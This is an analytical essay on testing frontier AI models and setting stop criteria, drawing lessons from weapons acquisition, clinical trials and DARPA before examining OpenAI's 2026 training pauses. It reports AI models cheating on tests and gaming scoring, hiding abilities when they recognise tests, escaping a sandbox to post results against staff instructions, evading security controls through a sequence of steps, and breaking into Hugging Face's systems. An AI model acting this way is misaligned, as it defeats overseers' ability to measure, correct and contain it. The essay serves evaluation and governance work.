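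A developer should still retest a model that failed for a known reason after fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer choose a candidate using one set of data, freeze it, and test it on another set. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in service, and a repaired version needs new test data, because the repair may have corrected only the model's answers to the questions that revealed the fault. A release criterion should therefore specify how many attempts the developer may make, and the published results should include every attempt.

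### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can be invalid even with enough independent trials, and running more won't fix it. Faults in the test can make it understate or overstate the model's abilities.

Weak elicitation hides abilities, so Kaur suggests that testers check their skill with a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. Suppose their method finds the ability in 90% of attempts on such a model and gives a false alarm in 10% of attempts on a harmless one. A negative result then cuts the odds that a new model is dangerous by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the method finds the ability only 20% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a negative result cuts the odds by only a fifth. Kaur finds that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate, which outsiders need to judge how much a negative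 result lowers the odds.

An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt. Repeating the same prompt can also reveal failures that a single try misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt 100 times on each model. About 5.5% of the answers were unsafe even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's answers vary least. A prompt with that failure rate looks safe in a single try about 19 times out of 20.

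A saturated test, on which the best models get nearly full marks, can't show how much further their abilities extend. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic called Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed almost all of it. Such a result shows that a model has reached the level of the exercises, but it can't rule out that the model has also reached a higher threshold, which a developer may need to do.

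Contamination, where a model has access to the answers, makes it look more capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions on a test on its own, but has seen the answers to 30% of them. It would score 58%, by getting all of the 30% it has seen and 40% of the remaining 70%. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found several cases of contamination, as well as agents that had exploited the scoring system without doing the task.

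Kouremetis, a researcher at the security company Dreadnode, measured how much such cheating inflates scores. In the experiment, 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three sets of instructions, and researchers audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. When the instructions prohibited cheating in detail and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions.

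Estimates of cheating depend heavily on who checks for it and how. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating, and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. An earlier US government audit had found cheating in only 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

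Inflated scores matter most for capability goals, since they can lead a developer to declare success too early. With a limit on dangerous abilities, they may instead lead the developer to stop sooner than necessary, though a model's rule-breaking during a test is also evidence of how it might behave on real tasks.

Even a very large sample can be misleading if the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 out of 1,000 tasks that it doesn't recognize as tests. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 100,000, so it has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Under the rule of three, that result would count as proof of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. With real customers, if the model never suspects a test, its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times that limit.

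Positive controls don't fully solve the problem of models hiding dangerous abilities in tests. As Kaur points out, the reference model may show its dangerous ability freely while the model under test hides it, in which case testers would overestimate how well their method works. A better check is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in closely watched real work.

### Failures that no test covers

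OpenAI had to rely on that kind of check in 2026, after it developed a model that could work on its own for very long periods and that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a small group of staff began using the model under monitoring, and it then behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

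In one case, staff told the model to share its results only on the company's internal chat. The task's instructions also included posting them on a public website, and the model posted them there. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model worked at the problem for an hour and found a way out. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

Running more of the same tests would not have revealed this failure. If a model needs an hour to get around a barrier, it could pass all of 30,000 ten-minute tests. In another case, each of the model's steps looked acceptable on its own, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was evading a security control. A test that scores actions individually would have missed this however many times OpenAI ran it.

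OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by late July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

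OpenAI based the new tests on past incidents, so the results are reasonable evidence that the safeguards work against failures it already knew about, but much weaker evidence that they would work against new kinds of failure. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. It did not publish how many situations it replayed or what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught.

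A developer can estimate the chance that its next incident will be of a kind it has not seen before. A method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a developer has recorded 100 incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 12%. The estimate assumes that the model and the work it does stay roughly the same, so the developer would have to start again with each major new model. A release criterion could require this figure to fall below a set level before access expands, which would make the claim "we have stopped finding new problems" testable.

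### What 25 scenarios can show

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks, including one for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the results. It counts as cheating tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

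| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test easily separates the models at the top of this table from those at the bottom, but it is much less reliable for distinguishing models with similar results. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the model would pass a 5% limit on its measured rate but fail if the upper end of the range had to meet the limit. Results also vary between models from the same company, so a good result for one model can't replace a test of the next.

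The choice of scenarios matters as much as the number of runs. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same average cheating rate, 4%, as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first would be safe to use for most work but useless for one kind, while the second would be slightly unreliable everywhere. If Gray Swan added five more scenarios like the one in which the first model cheats, that model's rate would rise to 20% (6 out of 30), while the second model's rate would stay at 4%. Running the same 25 scenarios more often would not reveal how much the average depends on which scenarios were chosen.

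*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that simple variations in a task's wording changed how often models cheated, and concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game. The ranking of models also depends on what a test measures. Google's newest Gemini models, for example, were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions.

Gray Swan handles several of the earlier problems well. It keeps its test items private to prevent contamination and publishes results for each environment, so a customer can look at the scenarios closest to its own work instead of the average. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

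### Testing by the builder and by an independent office

American defense programs divide testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, the program office and its contractor check whether a system meets its specifications and use the failures to improve it. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible, and testers from outside the program judge whether it is effective and suitable.

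In 1983, Congress created an independent office, led by a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee operational testing. A major program normally can't move to full-rate production until the Director has reported on the tests to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The law bars the contractor's staff from taking part in these tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

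Developmental testing is mainly verification, and operational testing is closer to validation. A program needs both. The first batch of equipment left over from Future Combat Systems, for example, met many of its requirements but turned out to have little military use.

Most testing of AI models is developmental. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model resembled an operational test in one important way, because people used the model for real work and found failures that earlier tests had missed. But OpenAI built the model, judged the results and decided when to restore access, whereas operational testers would have been able to disagree with OpenAI.

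An independent office for AI could keep its own private tasks and count every attempt, which would make it much harder for a developer to keep retesting a model until it passes. The office could test the complete product, with the tools customers will have and for as long as they will run it. It could also draw its scenarios from records of real use, as the imaginary lab does with its queue of requests. Kaur thinks the distinctive job of independent evaluators should be to judge how a developer's tests are designed, including whether the sample is large enough to support the claim. The UK institute, CAISI, METR and Gray Swan already do parts of this work.

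An independent office would need the same 30,000 clean results as the developer to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, and would probably have less computing power to run the trials.

It would also have much less time than military testers do. A year-long test is worth the wait for a weapon that may stay in service for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a year-long test of the first would have continued after it was no longer the company's best model. The military's usual compromise, which would suit AI better, is to buy a small number of units before operational testing is complete and have troops test those. A developer could offer a new model to a limited group of customers while independent testers watch how it behaves, and open it to everyone only after the testers have reported.

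## How other fields decide when to stop

An independent test can show that a system is failing, but a program stops only if somebody acts on the result. No criterion set in advance halted the Army, FBI or Navy programs. Other fields use such criteria. American law limits cost growth in major weapon programs, medical researchers decide in advance what evidence would end a trial, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, pays for projects one phase at a time. These rules differ in what triggers them, who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and how often they have stopped anything.

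### A limit on cost

Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to report cost growth to Congress, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. At first Congress relied on the reports alone, hoping that bad publicity would make the Pentagon control its costs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* quotes Senator John Tower's complaint that this was like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

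The trigger is the cost per unit, which the Pentagon calculates in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other divides only the procurement cost by it. If either figure rises too far above a baseline, the program is in breach.

| | Above the current baseline | Above the original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
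| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

A program is in breach if it exceeds the limit in either column. Suppose a missile was originally expected to cost $100 million, the Pentagon later reset the baseline to $130 million, and the price is now $150 million. That is 15% above the current baseline, which alone would be a significant breach, but it is also 50% above the original baseline, so the breach is critical. In 2005, when Congress was adding the original baseline to the law, 13 of the 17 reported breaches were measured against it.

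After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to report to Congress. A critical breach has had a stronger default since 2009: the Secretary of Defense must terminate the program unless he or she certifies five things. According to the U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, these are that:

- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
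- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
- the program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management is adequate to control costs.

The trigger is a number, but the override depends almost entirely on judgments. NASA lists "adequate" among the words that no test can verify, and "acceptable" and "reasonable" are no easier to test. The person who makes these judgments also runs the department that wants the weapon.

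The default has some force because the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from committing money to major contracts under a program that the secretary doesn't certify in time. Even if the secretary certifies the program, the Pentagon has to restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval, and can't sign most new contracts for it until it receives a new approval. That new approval is a resume condition, although the program never has to stop completely. The process can take 255 days from when a program manager first has good reason to believe that a critical breach has occurred.

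The law has rarely ended a program. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches in 47 programs from 1997 to 2009, including 39 critical ones. The Pentagon declined to recertify two of these programs, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense system, both before Congress made termination the default. GAO named five other programs that the Pentagon ended after a breach, but couldn't tell whether the breach was the reason.

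The number of terminations may understate the law's effect, because managers who fear a breach may control costs better. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reported that breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in GAO's period to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. But tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programs could also explain the decline, and managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach.

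The trigger often comes late. From 2007 to 2015, 20 of 37 breaches occurred during production, after the Pentagon had paid for most of the development and when it had fewer ways to restructure the program. Canceling a weapon then saves only the money not yet spent, so even a sensible official may decide to finish it.

It can also give a false alarm. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 of one small bomb but cut the order to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The cost of building each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the total cost per bomb rose by 17% because the Pentagon spread the fixed costs over fewer bombs. These figures imply fixed costs of about $166 million, or about $7,000 per bomb for the original order and $13,000 for the smaller one. The program was in breach even though nobody had mismanaged it. Since 2012, a program has been able to keep its milestone approval after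 a critical breach caused mainly by such a change in quantity.

### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent test of the law involves Sentinel, a nuclear missile unrelated to the FBI's software of the same name. It is meant to replace the Minuteman III, in service since the 1970s. In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach. By July, the Pentagon's estimate of the total cost had risen to about $141 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate.

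The Pentagon certified the program that month. It withdrew Sentinel's milestone approval and ordered a restructuring, as the law requires. Much of the cost growth had come from the silos, cables and launch centers rather than the missile. The program was still running in February 2026, and Scanlon (2026) reported in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that GAO had also found software delays.

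The decision to continue Sentinel may have been right, because the Minuteman is old and the United States will eventually need a new missile if it wants to keep missiles in silos. But an official who believed this in 2020 would have certified Sentinel at almost any price. The breach usefully forced the Pentagon to explain the overrun and redo its plans, but the law sets no cost above which officials must refuse certification.

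Representatives John Garamendi and Carlos Gimenez proposed a firmer limit in 2025 (ExecutiveGov). Their bill would have automatically canceled any program with two critical breaches (POGO, *Weekly Spotlight*, 2025). POGO, a watchdog group that supported the bill, complained in *Congress Must Pass Landmark Nunn-McCurdy Reform* that the existing law had become "an exercise in simply checking a box".

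Automatic cancellation would remove the secretary's override, but it would also end some programs worth keeping, because a program can be badly over budget and still produce something the military needs. GAO's list of programs with more than one breach includes the Javelin anti-tank missile and the Virginia-class submarine, which both became mainstays of the American military. The list counts significant breaches as well as critical ones, so the proposed rule wouldn't necessarily have canceled either program.

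The defense act that became law in December 2025 loosened the rule instead. A program is now normally covered at $1 billion of development spending or $4.5 billion of procurement, in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*. The old thresholds were about $525 million and $3.1 billion, in 2020 dollars. The act kept termination as the default but changed the second certification. The secretary used to certify that no cheaper alternative would meet the joint military requirement, which a council of senior officers reviewed. Now the secretary certifies only that no cheaper alternative would provide "acceptable capability", and there is no set requirement to judge that against.

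### Looking at a trial before it ends

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't. Researchers want to check the results while the trial is running, because they should stop giving the treatment if it is killing people and offer it to everyone if it is saving lives. But each additional check makes them more likely to mistake a chance difference between the groups for an effect of the treatment.

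Researchers testing a drug usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. This means the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. If the drug has no effect and they look at the data once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. That chance is higher if they look after each fifth of the data comes in and stop as soon as the difference passes 1.96 standard errors, because a difference that crosses the limit at the second look will stop the trial even if it would have shrunk again by the fourth.

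The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five looks and about 19% with ten, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Five independent looks would give a higher chance, 1 − 0.95⁵ or 23%, but these looks are not independent because each one includes all the earlier data.

O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed a correction that demands very strong evidence early and relaxes as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, researchers stop at look *k* if the difference exceeds this many standard errors:

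z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of data | Standard errors needed | Chance of a difference this large at this look, if the drug does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm across all five looks is now 5%. The limit at the last look is 2.04 instead of 1.96, so adding four chances to stop early makes the final test only slightly stricter.

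The correction protects mainly against declaring success too soon, and applying it equally to harm could be cruel. If 20 patients had died on a placebo by the first look, the ordinary limit of 1.96 standard errors would stop the trial once 35 had died on the drug, while the O'Brien–Fleming limit would let it continue until 62 had died. These figures assume that the two groups are the same size and deaths are fairly rare, in which case the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths is roughly the number of standard errors. To stop harmful trials sooner, researchers often set a lower limit for harm and accept more false alarms.

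The people who apply these limits usually do not run the trial. Large trials have an independent monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians, who see which patients received the drug while the investigators and the company do not. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and it can depart from the statistical limits if, for example, an unexpected side effect appears. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but a company that kept giving patients a drug after its committee had warned against it would find it very hard to defend this to regulators or a court.

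In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients told Pfizer that 82 people had died in the group taking its heart drug torcetrapib, compared with 51 in the other group. By the rough formula, the difference is 2.7 standard errors. Pfizer ended the drug's development at once, although it had spent around $800 million on it and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier.

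An earlier trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors already prescribed them and expected them to save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on two of the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. Researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989 on the monitoring committee's advice.

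Stopping a trial early for benefit can exaggerate the treatment's effect, even when stopping is the right decision, because such trials tend to stop when chance has made the treatment look especially good. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same questions that were not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the full trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have suggested a cut of about 43% (1 − 0.8 × 0.71).

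The problem of repeated looks is much worse for AI developers who monitor a system continuously. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day and the days are independent, it is 99% likely to raise at least one in 100 days. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore alarms. A developer therefore has to set the false alarm rate for the whole monitoring period, and should probably accept a higher rate for signs of danger than for signs of success.

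### Paying for one phase at a time

DARPA typically divides a research program into phases, and a contractor has to meet agreed targets in one phase to receive money for the next. The agency asks anyone who proposes a program to answer a list of questions that a former director, George Heilmeier, wrote in the 1970s. One of them is "What are the mid-term and final ‘exams’ to check for success?"

When a DARPA project misses a target, a program manager recommends whether to continue it. The main difference from Nunn–McCurdy is that funding usually stops unless DARPA acts, because later phases are usually contract options that lapse if not exercised. Anyone who wants the work to continue therefore has to make the case for it. Program managers also serve for only a few years, so the person who reviews a project in its later stages may not be the one who chose it.

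DARPA publishes few results of these reviews, so it is hard to know how often contractors miss a target and still get the money. The agency's best-documented numeric target comes from a prize, the Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest, within ten hours and with no human help. Fifteen vehicles started, and the most successful covered a little over seven miles.

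DARPA owed no one any money under the terms of the prize. It doubled the prize to $2 million and announced another race. For the second race, site visits and a qualifying round cut 195 applicants to 23 finalists, so DARPA did not have to judge every design on the main course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours.

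The two races show how a reasonable stop criterion can go wrong. If DARPA had decided beforehand to end the program unless a vehicle completed a tenth of the first course, it would have stopped 19 months before the program succeeded, because the best vehicle completed only about 5%. A rule based on progress between two attempts would have worked better, but it would have required paying for a second attempt. DARPA could accept that because the teams bore most of the costs and a crash in an empty desert hurt nobody. With a dangerous technology, it would also have had to weigh the risk of the second attempt.

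### Why people keep going

Program managers often continue a failing project longer than the evidence warrants. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment and have produced it in many laboratory experiments.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked business students to invest a company's research money in one of its two divisions. He then told some of them that the division had done badly and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the failing division gave it about $13 million on average, while those told that someone else had chosen it gave it about $9 million. Both groups had the same facts, so the extra $4 million seems to come from having made the original decision.

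In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor then started selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last million to finish the project. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 people whether they would spend $1 million on such a plane with no money already invested, and only 10 said yes.

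A project that has spent 90% of its budget is usually also close to completion, and closeness to completion may influence the decision to continue more than the money spent. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* and found that completion had the stronger effect. This is a problem for software, where projects are often reported as "ninety percent done" when much of the work remains.

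*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) reports a survey of information systems auditors about real software projects. Escalation was common, and the projects that escalated did worse on budget, schedule and results. Being close to completion was again one of the best explanations for escalation. But the auditors already knew how each project had ended, and a manager who persists with a struggling project and rescues it looks determined rather than biased. The laboratory studies avoid this problem but involve no real money or careers, so the evidence that people tend to escalate is stronger than the evidence of how much harm it does.

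Several methods seem to reduce escalation. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) reports an experiment in which people committed less money to a losing product if they had set minimum targets in advance, if they expected others to judge how they decided rather than the outcome, or if failure threatened them less. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave managers a failing product launch and found that committing beforehand to a decision rule or handing the decision to someone new helped, while better information alone helped little.

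Field evidence from banks supports giving the decision to someone new. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had recently changed wrote off more bad loans. But troubled banks are more likely to replace their managers, so it is hard to tell how much the new managers contributed.

Another study looked at a bank that watched risky borrowers more closely and sometimes gave their loans to a different officer. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that this reduced escalation once a loan had been classified as risky, but that officers avoided classifying loans that way in the first place. The weapon programs that reset their baselines were doing much the same. Anyone writing a stop criterion should worry about this side effect, because people have more reason not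 to report a trigger when reporting it has worse consequences for them.

### Rules that stop programs and rules that produce paperwork

A rule that makes stopping the default can still be weak if the default is easy to override. Under Nunn–McCurdy, stopping is the default, but one official can override it with a document that the official's own staff prepare, and no fact about a program's cost could prove the document wrong. A stronger rule would require the document to include something testable. For Sentinel, the rule could have required the secretary to name a price above which the Pentagon would choose another option.

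The decision to stop also has to belong to someone who can accept its consequences. The members of a trial's monitoring committee didn't invent the drug and don't lose their jobs if it fails. A Secretary of Defense who cancels a missile has to explain to Congress, the Air Force and several states why the country spent billions on a missile it won't get. In a frontier AI company, the people who would decide to stop are mostly the people who promised investors the system. It is easier to separate these roles before a training run starts, when nobody has yet had to defend a disappointing result.

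The timing of a review matters as much as its independence. A monitoring committee knows in advance when it will review the data, and the first review is early enough to prevent most of the harm. In weapons programs, more than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came after production had started. An AI company that tests for danger only just before releasing a model is in the Pentagon's position, because it has already spent most of the money and customers are waiting.

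A rule is also more likely to stop something if there is an alternative. When a trial ends, patients go back to the usual treatment, and DARPA can spend the money on other projects. The United States has only one program to replace the Minuteman. For the same reason, a government would find it easy to certify a leading AI developer as "essential to national security", especially if officials believed a rival country was close behind. A company could make stopping easier by keeping an older model in service and planning in advance what its researchers would do during a halt.

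The penalty for triggering a rule should fall on the program, not the person who reports the problem. Otherwise the people closest to a problem will behave like the loan officers. A rule can reduce this temptation by assigning the measurement to someone else. Pfizer's managers, for example, couldn't delay the count of deaths because other people did the counting.

All of this assumes that somebody can measure what should trigger the stop. Cost is about as easy to measure as anything in a large program, because it has a unit, accountants record it, and it rises gradually enough for an early limit to give warning before a later one is reached. Even so, people argue about baselines, and a cut in the number of bombs ordered can look like an overrun. Danger has no unit, and counting past disasters may give no warning of the first one.

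Clinical trials come closest to basing the decision to stop on harm itself, because they count deaths. This works because enough patients die for a difference to show, and a similar group without the drug shows how many would have died anyway. An AI developer has no comparison group for a catastrophe and can't wait for several to happen, so it has to use proxies such as test scores. Proxies have been misleading in medicine. Torcetrapib raised the "good" cholesterol that doctors associate with healthy hearts, and drugs for irregular heartbeats did suppress them, but in trials of both treatments, more patients died on the drug than in the comparison group.

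## Halting AI training in practice

OpenAI halted parts of its model training twice in 2026. It had promised in writing to halt training under certain conditions, so the two halts show how much it had decided in advance rather than under pressure.

### Clauses written before 2026

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, contains one of the oldest promises to stop. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter leaves the details to later agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

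This threshold is a number, but no observation would show whether it had been met. OpenAI would have to forecast a rival's success mostly from the outside, when even people with inside data disagreed about whether Anthropic's progress had doubled. It would also have to accept that the rival cared enough about safety, so it could decline to act whatever the forecast. If two companies adopted the clause, and each thought the other would probably succeed within two years, each would have to drop its own work to help with the other's.

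The halting clauses in frontier safety frameworks have a different trigger. METR describes them as commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the developer has suitable safeguards. Somebody therefore has to observe both the ability and the gap in the safeguards.

Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, so a tester would have to show that attackers could succeed with the model but not without it. Meta would also have to conclude that no mitigation would work, but a team that wants to continue can always propose another mitigation.

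G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, listed abilities that "could facilitate" biological or cyber threats, but a good textbook could arguably facilitate them too. Its fuller description is more useful because it specifies a person with only introductory experience in biology. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, described a model that would let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. That outcome is specific, but nobody can responsibly test it directly, so a tester would need a proxy. Magic called its levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests later. NVIDIA is unusual in METR's tally because it has a condition for halting development but no capability threshold, so that condition must depend on a broader judgment of risk.

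OpenAI's clause on cybersecurity is easier to observe than most of these, because a tester can see whether an exploit works. A model reaches the Critical level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, an ability OpenAI later found in Astra. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", which is the main gap.

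### The halt of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got around the company's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's security response began on 5 July, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. In the table, a workload is a job or kind of job that runs on the company's research computers.

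| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume | The break-in |
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity |
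| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold | To strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and still held back some smaller experimental runs | Further tests of Astra |

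While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller runs and used them to study how its models behaved. In mid-August, many other workloads were also still paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

This order is sensible because it lets a company learn how to restart safely while the riskiest work remains on hold. It also means that "pause" covers different measures, from a ban on certain tools to a delay in one very large training run.

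Other companies did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Anthropic may be right, but it is assessing its own guardrails. A company that pauses alone is delayed while its rivals continue, which is one argument for shared thresholds.

### What OpenAI had fixed beforehand

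OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set the Critical level, required safeguards during development, and specified who decides on them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the framework.

The framework explains the decision of 7 August fairly well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion about Astra to the previous night, after a few days of tests. The company therefore found a possible trigger, applied the consequence and told the public within about a day. The clause refers to a model that "reaches" the threshold, but OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had.

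The two-week pause is harder to trace to the framework. If it was over when OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that it paused this training after the break-in to harden its systems. The framework's thresholds are levels of ability, so a break-in does not cross one. OpenAI seems to have decided the length of the pause, the runs it covered and the new security requirements as it went along. It said the new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

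OpenAI paused RL for two weeks, but a three-day pause would not have broken any published limit either. Two weeks was not necessarily the wrong length, since nobody could have known in 2025 how long it would take to rebuild a research network after an unforeseen break-in. But even without predicting how a break-in would happen, OpenAI could have specified in advance which event would trigger a pause, for example "if a model gains access to a system outside the company without permission, then all runs with the same access stop".

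The confirmation of Astra's rating shows how much can depend on a vague word, even in a fairly testable clause. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it broke into both.

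These results are impressive, but the clause requires "many" systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes expert tests of two. OpenAI interpreted "many" cautiously. A developer more eager to continue could have argued that two systems are not many, and the clause's wording would not have settled the dispute.

The trigger also came late, because OpenAI already had a model that might be Critical while it was still introducing the controls that a Critical model needs. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI could have required the stricter controls to be ready by the time a model reached that lower level, so that the next model would not have been delayed.

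### The evidence for restarting

On 18 August, OpenAI came close to setting a condition for resuming its largest run. It wanted to assess the model's behavior in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Ten days later the run had resumed. OpenAI explained only that the new safety and security requirements "were put in place". This is evidence about the model's training environment, but it doesn't show what the smaller runs had revealed about the model, which was the other thing OpenAI had said it wanted to know.

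The same announcement includes encouraging results on behavior, though OpenAI presented them as part of the case for releasing Astra. Testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left decoy targets nearby to see whether the models would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The difference is far too large to be luck. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and further RL can change how a model behaves. Even for Astra itself, a clean record is limited evidence, since 100 clean tests would still be compatible with an attack rate of 3%.

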